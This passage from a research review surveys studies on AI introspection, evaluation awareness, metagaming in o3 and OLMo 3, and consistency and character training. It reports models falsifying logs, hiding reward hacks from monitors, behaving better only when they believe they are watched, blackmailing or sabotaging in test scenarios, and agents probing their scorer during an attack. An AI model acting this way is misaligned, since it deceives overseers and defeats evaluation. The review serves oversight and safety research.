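Several researchers doubt that a "yes" in these tests shows introspection. The simplest objection is that an injection makes a model say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that this happens in small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the injection's push toward yes on the detection question correlated at 0.999 with its push toward yes on a factual question whose answer was no.

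This explanation works less well for larger models. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did not answer yes to unrelated questions more often during an injection. In Gemma, the researchers sometimes got a detection from injecting either a direction or its exact opposite, which a single direction that promotes "yes" could not produce.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked Qwen3-235B strange control questions to check for a bias toward answering yes. At one of the better settings, the model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and claimed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 percent. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than either, so some detection remained after allowing for this bias. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection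 as to say that it had received one itself.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that models often detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9 percent at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of trials at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8 percent were "apple". The injection itself may explain the correct answers, since it makes the model more likely to write the concept's name.

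The model may not even be detecting the injection itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell injected thoughts from manipulated text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything unusual, and that good scores don't show that a model represents its own states as states.

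A model that detects an injection is using information absent from its text, but it could do this with only a general mechanism for detecting unusual activations. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that a model could report its goals or the real reasons for an answer.

### Habits learned from examples

SFT on fixed data does produce another kind of self-knowledge, which researchers call behavioral self-awareness. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that showed a habit without describing it, and the models could then describe the habit when asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites one case in which a model trained on insecure code could state that it writes insecure code. Behavioral self-awareness requires neither contrastive training nor the model's own samples.

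These self-descriptions can also change as further training changes the model's behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause broadly harmful behavior, then on data known to reverse it. Without being shown examples of its own behavior, the model rated itself as more harmful after the first step than before fine-tuning or after the second step.

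Training writes a habit into the weights, where it affects every conversation, whereas an injected concept leaves the weights unchanged and lasts for one trial. A model therefore can't learn about an injection in advance.

A model may also describe a habit correctly without examining itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to the weights is enough to produce this kind of self-description, and that adding a single direction to the activations can fully reproduce it. If such a direction makes risk more attractive, the model will choose risky options and will probably use words like "bold" when asked about itself. The same change produces both the behavior and an accurate description of it, even though the model never observed the behavior. Detecting an injected concept is harder to explain this way, because a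 direction for bread has no obvious link to the claim that someone has interfered.

### Predicting one's own answers

A model can also try to predict what it would do. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. The models had to answer without writing out the response or any reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

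Binder and colleagues then recorded a model's real answers and used them to fine-tune it on about 30,000 questions of this kind. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the training examples contained everything there was to learn, the second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. Accuracy on new kinds of task was as follows:

| Model whose answers they predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
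|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent.

In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training on questions about itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent, so it was not relying only on memorized facts about its earlier behavior.

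Binder and colleagues' training data came from the model, as do labels for what a model knows. But they collected the answers once, before training, and then trained on them with ordinary SFT, using no contrast.

They suggest that the model privately works out its answer and then reads the property off that answer. A model has an advantage at this because it can run its own computation and another model can't. Singh and colleagues accept that this is privileged access but point out that it doesn't require a model to represent its own states. The skill is also narrow. Models failed to predict properties of longer texts, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and the training didn't consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

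Models can predict some of their own behavior without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) compared about ten models on tasks such as predicting a particular word of their answer or recognizing which of several similar prompts had produced it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' comparison, because the other models had not trained on examples of the behavior they predicted.

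Naphade and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. The model then got better at naming the assigned word when asked what its first or second word would be, though it had never trained on such questions. They see this as explaining how ordinary SFT can teach introspection. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to link each prompt with a word and produced that word whenever the prompt appeared. Asking the same question about another model's first word would help distinguish between these explanations.

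In both kinds of self-prediction, the model reports what its weights would lead it to write. To detect an injection, it has to identify a difference between its current activations and those its weights and the text would normally produce. A model could therefore be good at either task without being able to do the other.

### The missing comparison

These experiments show that models can gain several kinds of self-knowledge from fixed data, but not whether training on a model's own samples would add anything. For concept injection, the researchers compared DPO with SFT only on text the model hadn't written. The later RLVR checkpoint can't isolate the effect of the model's own samples, because it had already been through DPO.

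The obvious experiment is to repeat the comparison with pairs of answers written by OLMo itself. The SFT checkpoint would write several answers to each of the same 5,000 prompts, and a judge would pick the best and the worst. One copy of the model would train on these pairs with DPO, and another would train on only the preferred answers with SFT. A third copy would also train with DPO, but on new pairs generated by its current version throughout training.

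The experimenters would need to match the two sets of pairs on how much the answers in each pair differ in quality. Many of OLMo's existing pairs combine an answer from a large Qwen3 model with one from a much smaller model, and two answers from the same checkpoint would usually be closer in quality. If training on OLMo's own pairs worked less well, this weaker contrast could be the reason. The experimenters would also have to compare the copies at equal false positive rates, since one might detect more injections only because it answers yes more readily.

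*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes something similar for trained habits. It trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make models describe habits they had acquired in fine-tuning. After SFT, the adapter produced descriptions for models it had not trained on, and the researchers graded these for accuracy. They then ran DPO on pairs in which the preferred description scored at least 7 and beat the rejected one by at least 2 points. The system had generated these descriptions itself, but the grading also directly rewarded accurate self-description, which OLMo's preference pairs did not, so any improvement could come from either the self-generated text or the grading.

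## Noticing tests and graders

A concept-injection test measures what a model can report about its own activations. Situational awareness also covers the model's circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it and how they will score its answer. Models that reason in writing sometimes comment on these circumstances. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, occasionally wrote "This looks like a test of alignment" when researchers were checking whether it would behave as its developers intended. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. It is easiest to measure when the model states it in its reasoning, so most of the figures below count such statements.

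There are two main explanations for the habit. One is that training with rewards selects for reasoning about how the reward works. The other is that models learn the habit from text about AI testing, including other models' reasoning.

### How a reward can favor thinking about the grader

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a programming task, and hidden tests determine the reward. In two of them the model considers what the tests will probably check, and both pass. In the other six it doesn't, and two of those pass. The average reward is 0.5, so under the weighting used for OLMo 3 each success gets +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The two rollouts in which the model considered the tests have a total weight of +1, and the other six have −1. The update therefore makes thinking about the tests more likely, even though nobody intended to reward it.

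This can happen without cheating, since thinking about the tests may just remind the model of a case it would have missed. But rollouts with and without such thinking must pass at different rates, or the weights would cancel.

The effect doesn't depend on penalizing failures either. If a developer keeps only the four successful rollouts and runs SFT on them, half of the training answers consider the tests, compared with a quarter of the original eight. The same filter would work on answers from another model. But if the success rates stay the same, filtering a second batch from the updated model raises the share from 50 to 75 percent, while more passes over the first four answers keep training the model toward 50 percent.

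In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player of a tabletop game uses knowledge that their character doesn't have. They suspect that enough reinforcement learning on a capable model will tend to produce such reasoning, because it could help with many kinds of task.

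The rival view is that a model that has read about AI tests will write about them whenever its situation resembles one. Text can teach a model to act differently when tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, experimented on models that had learned from synthetic documents to add type hints, a kind of optional annotation, to Python code when being evaluated. Extra type hints then served as a sign that the models had noticed a test.

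Both explanations can be true. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that appears in some rollouts, and the first examples probably come from training text. But only under the selection argument should we expect the habit to grow during training with rewards even when developers add no new text about testing.

### o3 before its safety training

Schoen, of the evaluation organization Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, studied part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable. This training came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. Over its course, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't started calling every test an alignment test. Metagaming, the broader category, increased on both kinds of test.

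Longer reasoning could produce such an increase by giving the model more chances to mention a test. To check this, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked at the Log Falsification scenario, in which the model records values above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. Metagaming rose steadily there while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

The researchers also varied the incentives in a question-answering test. In one version, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In the other, scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, which is hard to explain if that reasoning is just a stock phrase the model repeats in every test.

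The training seems to have made o3 more inclined to think about tests, but not better at recognizing them. When the researchers showed it finished transcripts and asked which came from evaluations, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. The model could also be wrong about tests, and in some transcripts it used "evaluation" and "training environment" almost interchangeably.

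The model's vocabulary supports both explanations. As training went on, the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find this odd vocabulary, which probably developed during training. But the model also used "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or testing, and used it more often than "OpenAI" in the five scenarios that the researchers studied most closely. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, so the model must have learned this association from text.

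If rewards did select for metagaming, successful cheating was probably not the main reason. Observed successful reward hacking, or earning reward through shortcuts the developers didn't intend, remained very rare across the training tasks. In at least one scenario, misaligned behavior also didn't increase overall. In that scenario, the model gives private answers to a survey about its future powers and then has to send a copy to a safety board. It reasoned more and more about oversight during training, but falsified its answers about as often at the end as at the start.

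The timing fits the selection argument, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya report similar increases in more recent training runs. A run with random rewards would test this argument more directly. If statements about tests increased just as much in that run, selection could not be the cause.

### Between capability training and release

After this stage o3 went through further training, including alignment training, before its release. The results varied widely between scenarios.

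| Scenario | Metagaming after capability training | Metagaming in the released model | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be solved | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Alignment training therefore doesn't reliably remove metagaming. It could even reward it, since a model can pass an alignment exercise either by following its developers' principles or by working out which answer the exercise rewards. When the model guesses wrong, adjusting the guess may be a smaller change than giving up the habit of guessing.

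The improvement in Log Falsification is the most encouraging result and the hardest to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own sake or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

In ordinary use, metagaming seems to be rare. A monitor flagged it, and people confirmed it, in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company and about 0.03 percent of model turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The two samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable, and neither rate includes cases the monitor missed. The models didn't show awareness of being in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

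### Stage by stage in OLMo 3

Outsiders can inspect OLMo 3's training data, but not o3's. Only the last stage of OLMo 3's training, RLVR, uses the model's own outputs. There was reason to suspect that this stage increases evaluation awareness, because OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's outputs express awareness of being evaluated nearly twice as often as OLMo-3-32B-Think's, and the main difference between the two models is about three more weeks of RLVR.

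Researchers therefore gave the 32B checkpoints 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, mostly harmful requests and attempts to trick a model into complying. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times, and a judge model marked the answers whose reasoning included the possibility that the model was being tested.

At the end of initial training, only about 1.2 percent of the base model's reasoning mentioned a test. The rate was high throughout SFT, though it fell slightly. It was much lower after DPO, then rose by a factor of about 1.5 on average during RLVR. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts and the lowest rate, it rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

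OLMo learned to talk about tests during SFT by copying a model that already did. The researchers compared the answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers, and 21 percent of them mention a test. DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so the habit OLMo imitated may have come from DeepSeek-R1's rewards.

The drop after DPO is more puzzling. Eight percent of the preferred answers mention a test, compared with 1.6 percent of the rejected answers to the same prompts. The researchers suggested that the rate fell because 8 percent is still less than the 21 percent in SFT. A commenter objected that DPO doesn't work this way, because it trains on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

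Suppose that an answer either mentions a test or doesn't, and that the model learns a single probability p of mentioning one, starting from p_ref. Let a be the share of preferred answers that mention a test and b the share of rejected ones, and suppose the two are independent within a pair. The DPO loss is then lowest when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\left(\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

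With a = 0.08 and b = 0.016, the expression in the large brackets is about 5.3, so p should rise from any starting point. With β = 1, p would rise from 21 percent to about 59 percent.

The commenter's objection is sound, so the drop needs another explanation. DPO's effect may differ between prompts, or mentions of a test may tend to occur with other features that DPO makes less likely. DPO can also move probability to answers that appear in neither half of a pair, as in the example with answers A, B and C.

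The researchers couldn't examine the RLVR training text because the rollouts aren't public. But the model wrote that text itself, so the increase can't come from copying new examples written by another model. The increase is therefore the best evidence for selection in OLMo, although longer reasoning or some other side effect of reinforcement learning could also raise the rate.

These prompts make it hard to say what counts as evaluation awareness. Another commenter pointed out that in some of the marked answers, the model only wondered whether the user was joking or testing an AI's limits. A model could reasonably wonder this about a harmful request without believing that its developers are evaluating it.

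The same problem affects estimates of how test awareness changes a model's behavior. An earlier study had found that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often when their answers mentioned a test. But a blatantly harmful prompt makes a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. When the researchers compared answers to the same question, the difference in refusals tended to grow during RLVR, though it varied widely between checkpoints, and it showed no clear trend during SFT.

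### Smaller differences on other prompts

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested OLMo 3 at the same stages on 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say something they believe is false. Each checkpoint answered each prompt three times. The table shows the percentage of answers in which a judge model found any sign of evaluation awareness.

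| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SFT | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| RLVR | 3.2 | 6.1 |

SFT raised the rate in both models, as it did on the safety prompts. But DPO lowered it only in the 7B model. RLVR clearly raised it in the 32B model, by a factor of 1.6, but the 7B model's increase from 2.5 to 3.2 percent could be chance. Nearly all of the signs were weak or ambiguous, and after SFT no checkpoint stated the awareness clearly in more than about 0.2 percent of its answers.

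The method probably lowered these rates. The judge was told to choose the lower category when in doubt, and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so any later remark about a test would be missing. The sharp drop after DPO may therefore be specific to harmful requests or to how the first group of researchers measured awareness.

Heidari and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness inside the models. They took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. They measured how far new prompts lay along this direction. At the best layer of each of the six models they tested, a random real conversation scored higher than a random benchmark prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

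The OLMo base models already made this distinction. It became sharper after SFT, and the direction then hardly changed through DPO and RLVR. Benchmark prompts and real conversations also differ in topic, style and length, which may explain some of the separation. Even so, the result agrees with what Schoen and Nitishinskaya found in o3. A model can learn from text what tests look like, and reinforcement learning mainly affects how often it mentions them.

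### When the statements disappear

Whether a model internally represented a prompt as a test was largely separate from whether its output mentioned one. Across the six models, the correlation between the internal measure and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19, which was mostly no better than a random direction would give. The two are still connected, since strengthening the test side of the direction made most of the models' outputs mention tests more. But a model may represent a prompt as a test even when its output doesn't mention one.

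Training can also make a model stop mentioning a behavior that it continues. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

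Anyone who counted only the model's mentions of hacks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

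The Google run concerned hacking, but a model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use Python type hints more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7 points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65 points more often.

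A model that says it is in a test or simulation may behave better or worse than usual. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind sorted Gemini's answers in three tests of ethical behavior by what the model thought the situation was. Gemini behaved better than usual when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought the same kind of scenario was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. These are correlations, so the interpretation may not have caused the behavior. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise notes that models can comply more readily with harmful requests if they see no real consequences.

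In some models, statements about being tested may have little effect on the answers. When researchers inserted such statements into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removed them, the answers changed only slightly. But a model may process inserted text differently from its own, and detecting the insertion would give it more evidence that it is being tested.

The measure also depends heavily on the prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no stated awareness of being tested in most open-weight models when they act as agents with an opportunity to misbehave. It also finds that removing instructions to reflect on the situation can eliminate stated awareness even in capable models. So although a high rate is good evidence that a model thinks about tests, a low or falling rate is poor evidence that it doesn't.

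### Good behavior that depends on being watched

Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave when nobody is checking. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks when it believes someone is watching and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If it believes someone is watching in 90 percent of tests but only 10 percent of real tasks, it will misbehave in 2.9 percent of the tests and 18.1 percent of the real tasks. A model could therefore look safe in testing without being safe in use. A model might also behave well in real use for years only because it wrongly believes someone is monitoring it.

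There is some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, behaved well in test scenarios partly because it thought they were fake. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during the model's alignment training, many of which related to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these features made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. This result is consistent with that explanation, though the intervention may have disturbed other things too.

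Attention to the grader can also lead directly to harm. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

Monitoring in real use can catch some of what tests miss, but it is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring can also help select for the hidden misbehavior it is meant to detect. When developers catch a model misbehaving, they may turn the case into a new test and train the model until it passes. This training removes the misbehavior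 they caught, but a model that misbehaves only when it correctly believes nobody is watching would pass every one of those tests.

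## Alignment training built from the model's own answers

It is hard to detect when a model behaves well only because it seems to be observed, but other inconsistencies are easy to demonstrate. A model may answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests it, which researchers call sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the user presents the same request as a role-play, one kind of jailbreak. In both cases the model already responds well to the plain prompt, so developers can use that response as a training target.

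### Matching the response to a plain prompt

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. Suppose the plain prompt is the pencil question with two options, (A) 11 and (B) 13, and the model answers B. The wrapped prompt adds "I'm fairly sure it's A, but you know best" before the same question.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method, works on outputs. The model answers the plain prompt, then goes through SFT on the wrapped prompt with that answer as the target:

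$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,p_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot\,|\,p_{\text{plain}})$$

Here π₀ is the model before this training. It generates all the targets in advance, so they are the model's own text but don't change during training.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations and uses no answers at all:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{0,t,l}(p_{\text{plain}}) \big\|^2$$

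The activations h at token t and layer l come from the current model on the wrapped prompt and from the starting model on the plain one. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, which in the example are the question and its options. In the wrapped prompt, the user's sentence influences the activations at these tokens, and ACT trains the model to remove that influence.

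For the sycophancy tests, Irpan and colleagues trained on questions from several benchmarks and tested on MMLU, with a user suggesting a wrong answer. The table shows how often two of the five models avoided the suggested answer, and their accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B, avoided | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoided | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
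| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| DPO | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| SFT on an older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Across the four Gemma models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, BCT and ACT raised sycophancy avoidance by about 10 to 15 points and never lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 2.4 points. Gemini was less sycophantic to begin with and gained less.

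ACT did about as well as BCT on the Gemma models without training on any answer text. The model's behavior on the plain prompt was therefore a useful target even when training didn't use text the model had written. The two methods also change a model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss.

The DPO runs used the model's answer to the plain prompt as the preferred answer and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. DPO was the best method for the smallest Gemma model and the worst for Gemini. Before training, that Gemma model avoided the suggested answer only 49 percent of the time. One possible reason for the difference, which Irpan and colleagues did not test, is that a model that already resists the user's suggestion answers both prompts correctly, so DPO trains it against a correct answer.

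For jailbreaks, they trained on 830 to 1,330 examples in which the model refused a plain request but answered the same request when it was wrapped in a jailbreak. The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled in one test. The second is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered in another.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
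|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 / 98.1 | 76.4 / 97.1 | 67.8 / 98.1 |
| BCT | 33.7 / 92.4 | 11.0 / 89.4 | 2.9 / 73.1 |
| ACT | 72.4 / 100 | 56.3 / 100 | 52.2 / 95.2 |
| DPO | 20.8 / 91.4 | 5.6 / 76.2 | 3.5 / 63.8 |
| SFT on an older model's answers | 3.9 / 81.9 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 11.2 / 87.5 |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT but made the models refuse more harmless requests. The test included only about 100 harmless requests, so differences of a few points mean little.

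### Targets from an older model

Developers often reuse safety data that an earlier model wrote. Irpan and colleagues point out that these answers may follow guidelines the developer has since changed, and may be worse than what the current model could write. Sampling new training targets from the current model avoids both problems.

The second problem can be large. In the sycophancy experiments, the older answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and training on them cut Gemini's MMLU accuracy by 24 points. For jailbreaks, the older answers came from the previous generation of the same model family. Gemma 3 models trained on Gemma 2's answers fulfilled fewer harmful requests than after BCT, but they also refused more harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern when trained on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower after training on these older answers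 than after BCT.

These comparisons show that training on bad targets harms a model, but they don't show that good targets must come from the model itself. Testing that would require training a model on answers from a different model of equal ability. Irpan and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for future work.

### Fresh answers to the wrapped prompt

BCT never trains on an answer that has started to go wrong. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with OPCT, a form of on-policy self-distillation. The current model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores each token of that answer as if it were a response to the plain prompt. If the answer to the pencil question begins "You're right, it's A", the frozen copy gives those words a low probability because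 its prompt doesn't contain the user's suggestion, and training then makes the current model less likely to produce them.

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT on three model families for each task. The models adopted the user's mistake in 15.4 percent of answers before training, 11.2 percent after BCT and 8.1 percent after OPCT. The researchers also trained an attacking model to find new jailbreaks against each trained model. Models trained with OPCT resisted about 99 percent of these attacks. BCT did worse, but the paper gives conflicting figures. The abstract gives 87 percent as BCT's defense rate, while the introduction gives 87 percent as the attacker's success rate on the harmful behaviors.

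BCT also caused capability losses that OPCT largely avoided, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. Gentler SFT settings might have prevented some of these losses, as they did in Joshi and colleagues' experiments on forgetting.

This is the most direct evidence that fresh samples make good behavior more consistent, because the same starting model supplies the training signal in both methods. But OPCT differs from BCT in several ways. In OPCT, the model answers the wrapped prompt instead of the plain one, keeps writing new answers, and gets a score for every token under reverse KL. Zhao and colleagues found that the direction of the KL alone can matter in distillation, so fresh samples may not account for all of the improvement.

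### Character training

While consistency training protects a response that the model already gives, character training tries to give a model new traits that persist across conversations. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the method and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a malicious one.

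Training has two stages. In the first, another model, GLM 4.5 Air, plays the character and writes the preferred answers for DPO. The model in training writes the rejected answers, without any instruction to play the character. In the second stage, the model goes through SFT on 12,000 texts that it wrote after DPO. 10,000 are reflections on its character, written in response to prompts such as a request for its own biography. The other 2,000 are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. The model had the list of traits in context while writing, but Maiya and colleagues removed the list before training.

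In a robustness test, the models were told to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and a classifier predicted the character from each answer. On average, models trained in both stages stayed in character better than models trained only with DPO, and much better than models given only a description of the character in their prompt.

In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model then had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". The table shows the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means it always identified the intended character.

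| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then the model's own reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helped, but it also more than doubled the amount of training text and added long conversations. This test measured behavior later in a conversation, while each DPO example had only one user message and one answer. Maiya and colleagues did not try reflections and conversations written by GLM 4.5 Air, so their results don't show whether it matters that the model wrote its own. They name the source of this data as a question for future research.

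### Faults that become consistent

Maiya and colleagues' method also worked for the malicious character, which gives subtly harmful advice. Training a model on its own text can make its behavior more stable, whether good or bad.

Consistency training has the same weakness. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the plain request, because otherwise they could have trained it to be consistently unsafe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and the broad misbehavior that can follow training on narrowly harmful data, but they made sycophancy worse.

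Training a model on its own majority answers can strengthen or weaken a habit, depending on how common the habit already is. Suppose a developer makes a model consistent by having it answer each question five times and training it to give the majority answer. If 70 percent of the model's answers flatter the user, the majority answer is flattering 84 percent of the time. If the trained model matches that rate and the developer repeats the procedure, the share rises to 97 percent. A habit that starts at 30 percent falls to 16 percent and then to 3 percent. Africa and Mani suspect, however, that how an answer is selected matters less than how the procedure for generating the training answers shifts the model's behavior.

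BCT can make a model consistent without making it correct, because it trains the model to repeat its answer to the plain prompt even if that answer is wrong. A model that ignores users' suggestions completely also ignores the correct ones. If it is right 80 percent of the time on its own, it will do no better when offered answers by an expert who is right 95 percent of the time. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this problem.

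Training a model on its own answers can also make them less varied, and chat models already cover a narrower range of topics than their base models. After BCT, Gemini tended to refuse jailbreaks directly, while after ACT it more often explained its refusal or played along without giving harmful information. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT made Gemini's responses more uniform because it trains on specific answers. Maiya and colleagues found that the model's conversations with itself were far more varied than its reflections. Including these conversations in training reduced the loss of quality and variety that can follow training on a model's own text.

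### Advice, stories and documents

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that what a text teaches can matter far more than whether the model would normally have written it. In their main tests, Claude acts as an agent in fictional situations where it can protect itself or its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. The table shows how often it did so after SFT on various datasets.

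| Training data | How Claude wrote the answers | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Good behavior in dilemmas like those in the tests | Without special instructions | 15% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | With instructions to consider its values, which the researchers removed before training | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | With instructions, but without a final revision | 19% |
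| Advice to users who face dilemmas | With instructions and a final revision to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude | about 1% |

Claude wrote all of these answers, and the data stayed fixed during training. Training on its ordinary answers helped only a little, even though they showed the right behavior in situations very similar to the tests. Training on answers that explained the reasons for behaving well helped much more.

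Training on the advice data also generalized to very different situations. In that data, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, while in the tests Claude has to act and can use tools. With only 3 million tokens, the revised advice worked about as well as the best dataset of test-like dilemmas, which had about 85 million. The revised advice improved Claude's behavior more than that dataset did in a separate, broader audit.

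Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on text that looked nothing like Claude's answers. It included fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. A base model wrote the first set of stories, and Claude wrote the documents. In one experiment, training on a large set of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

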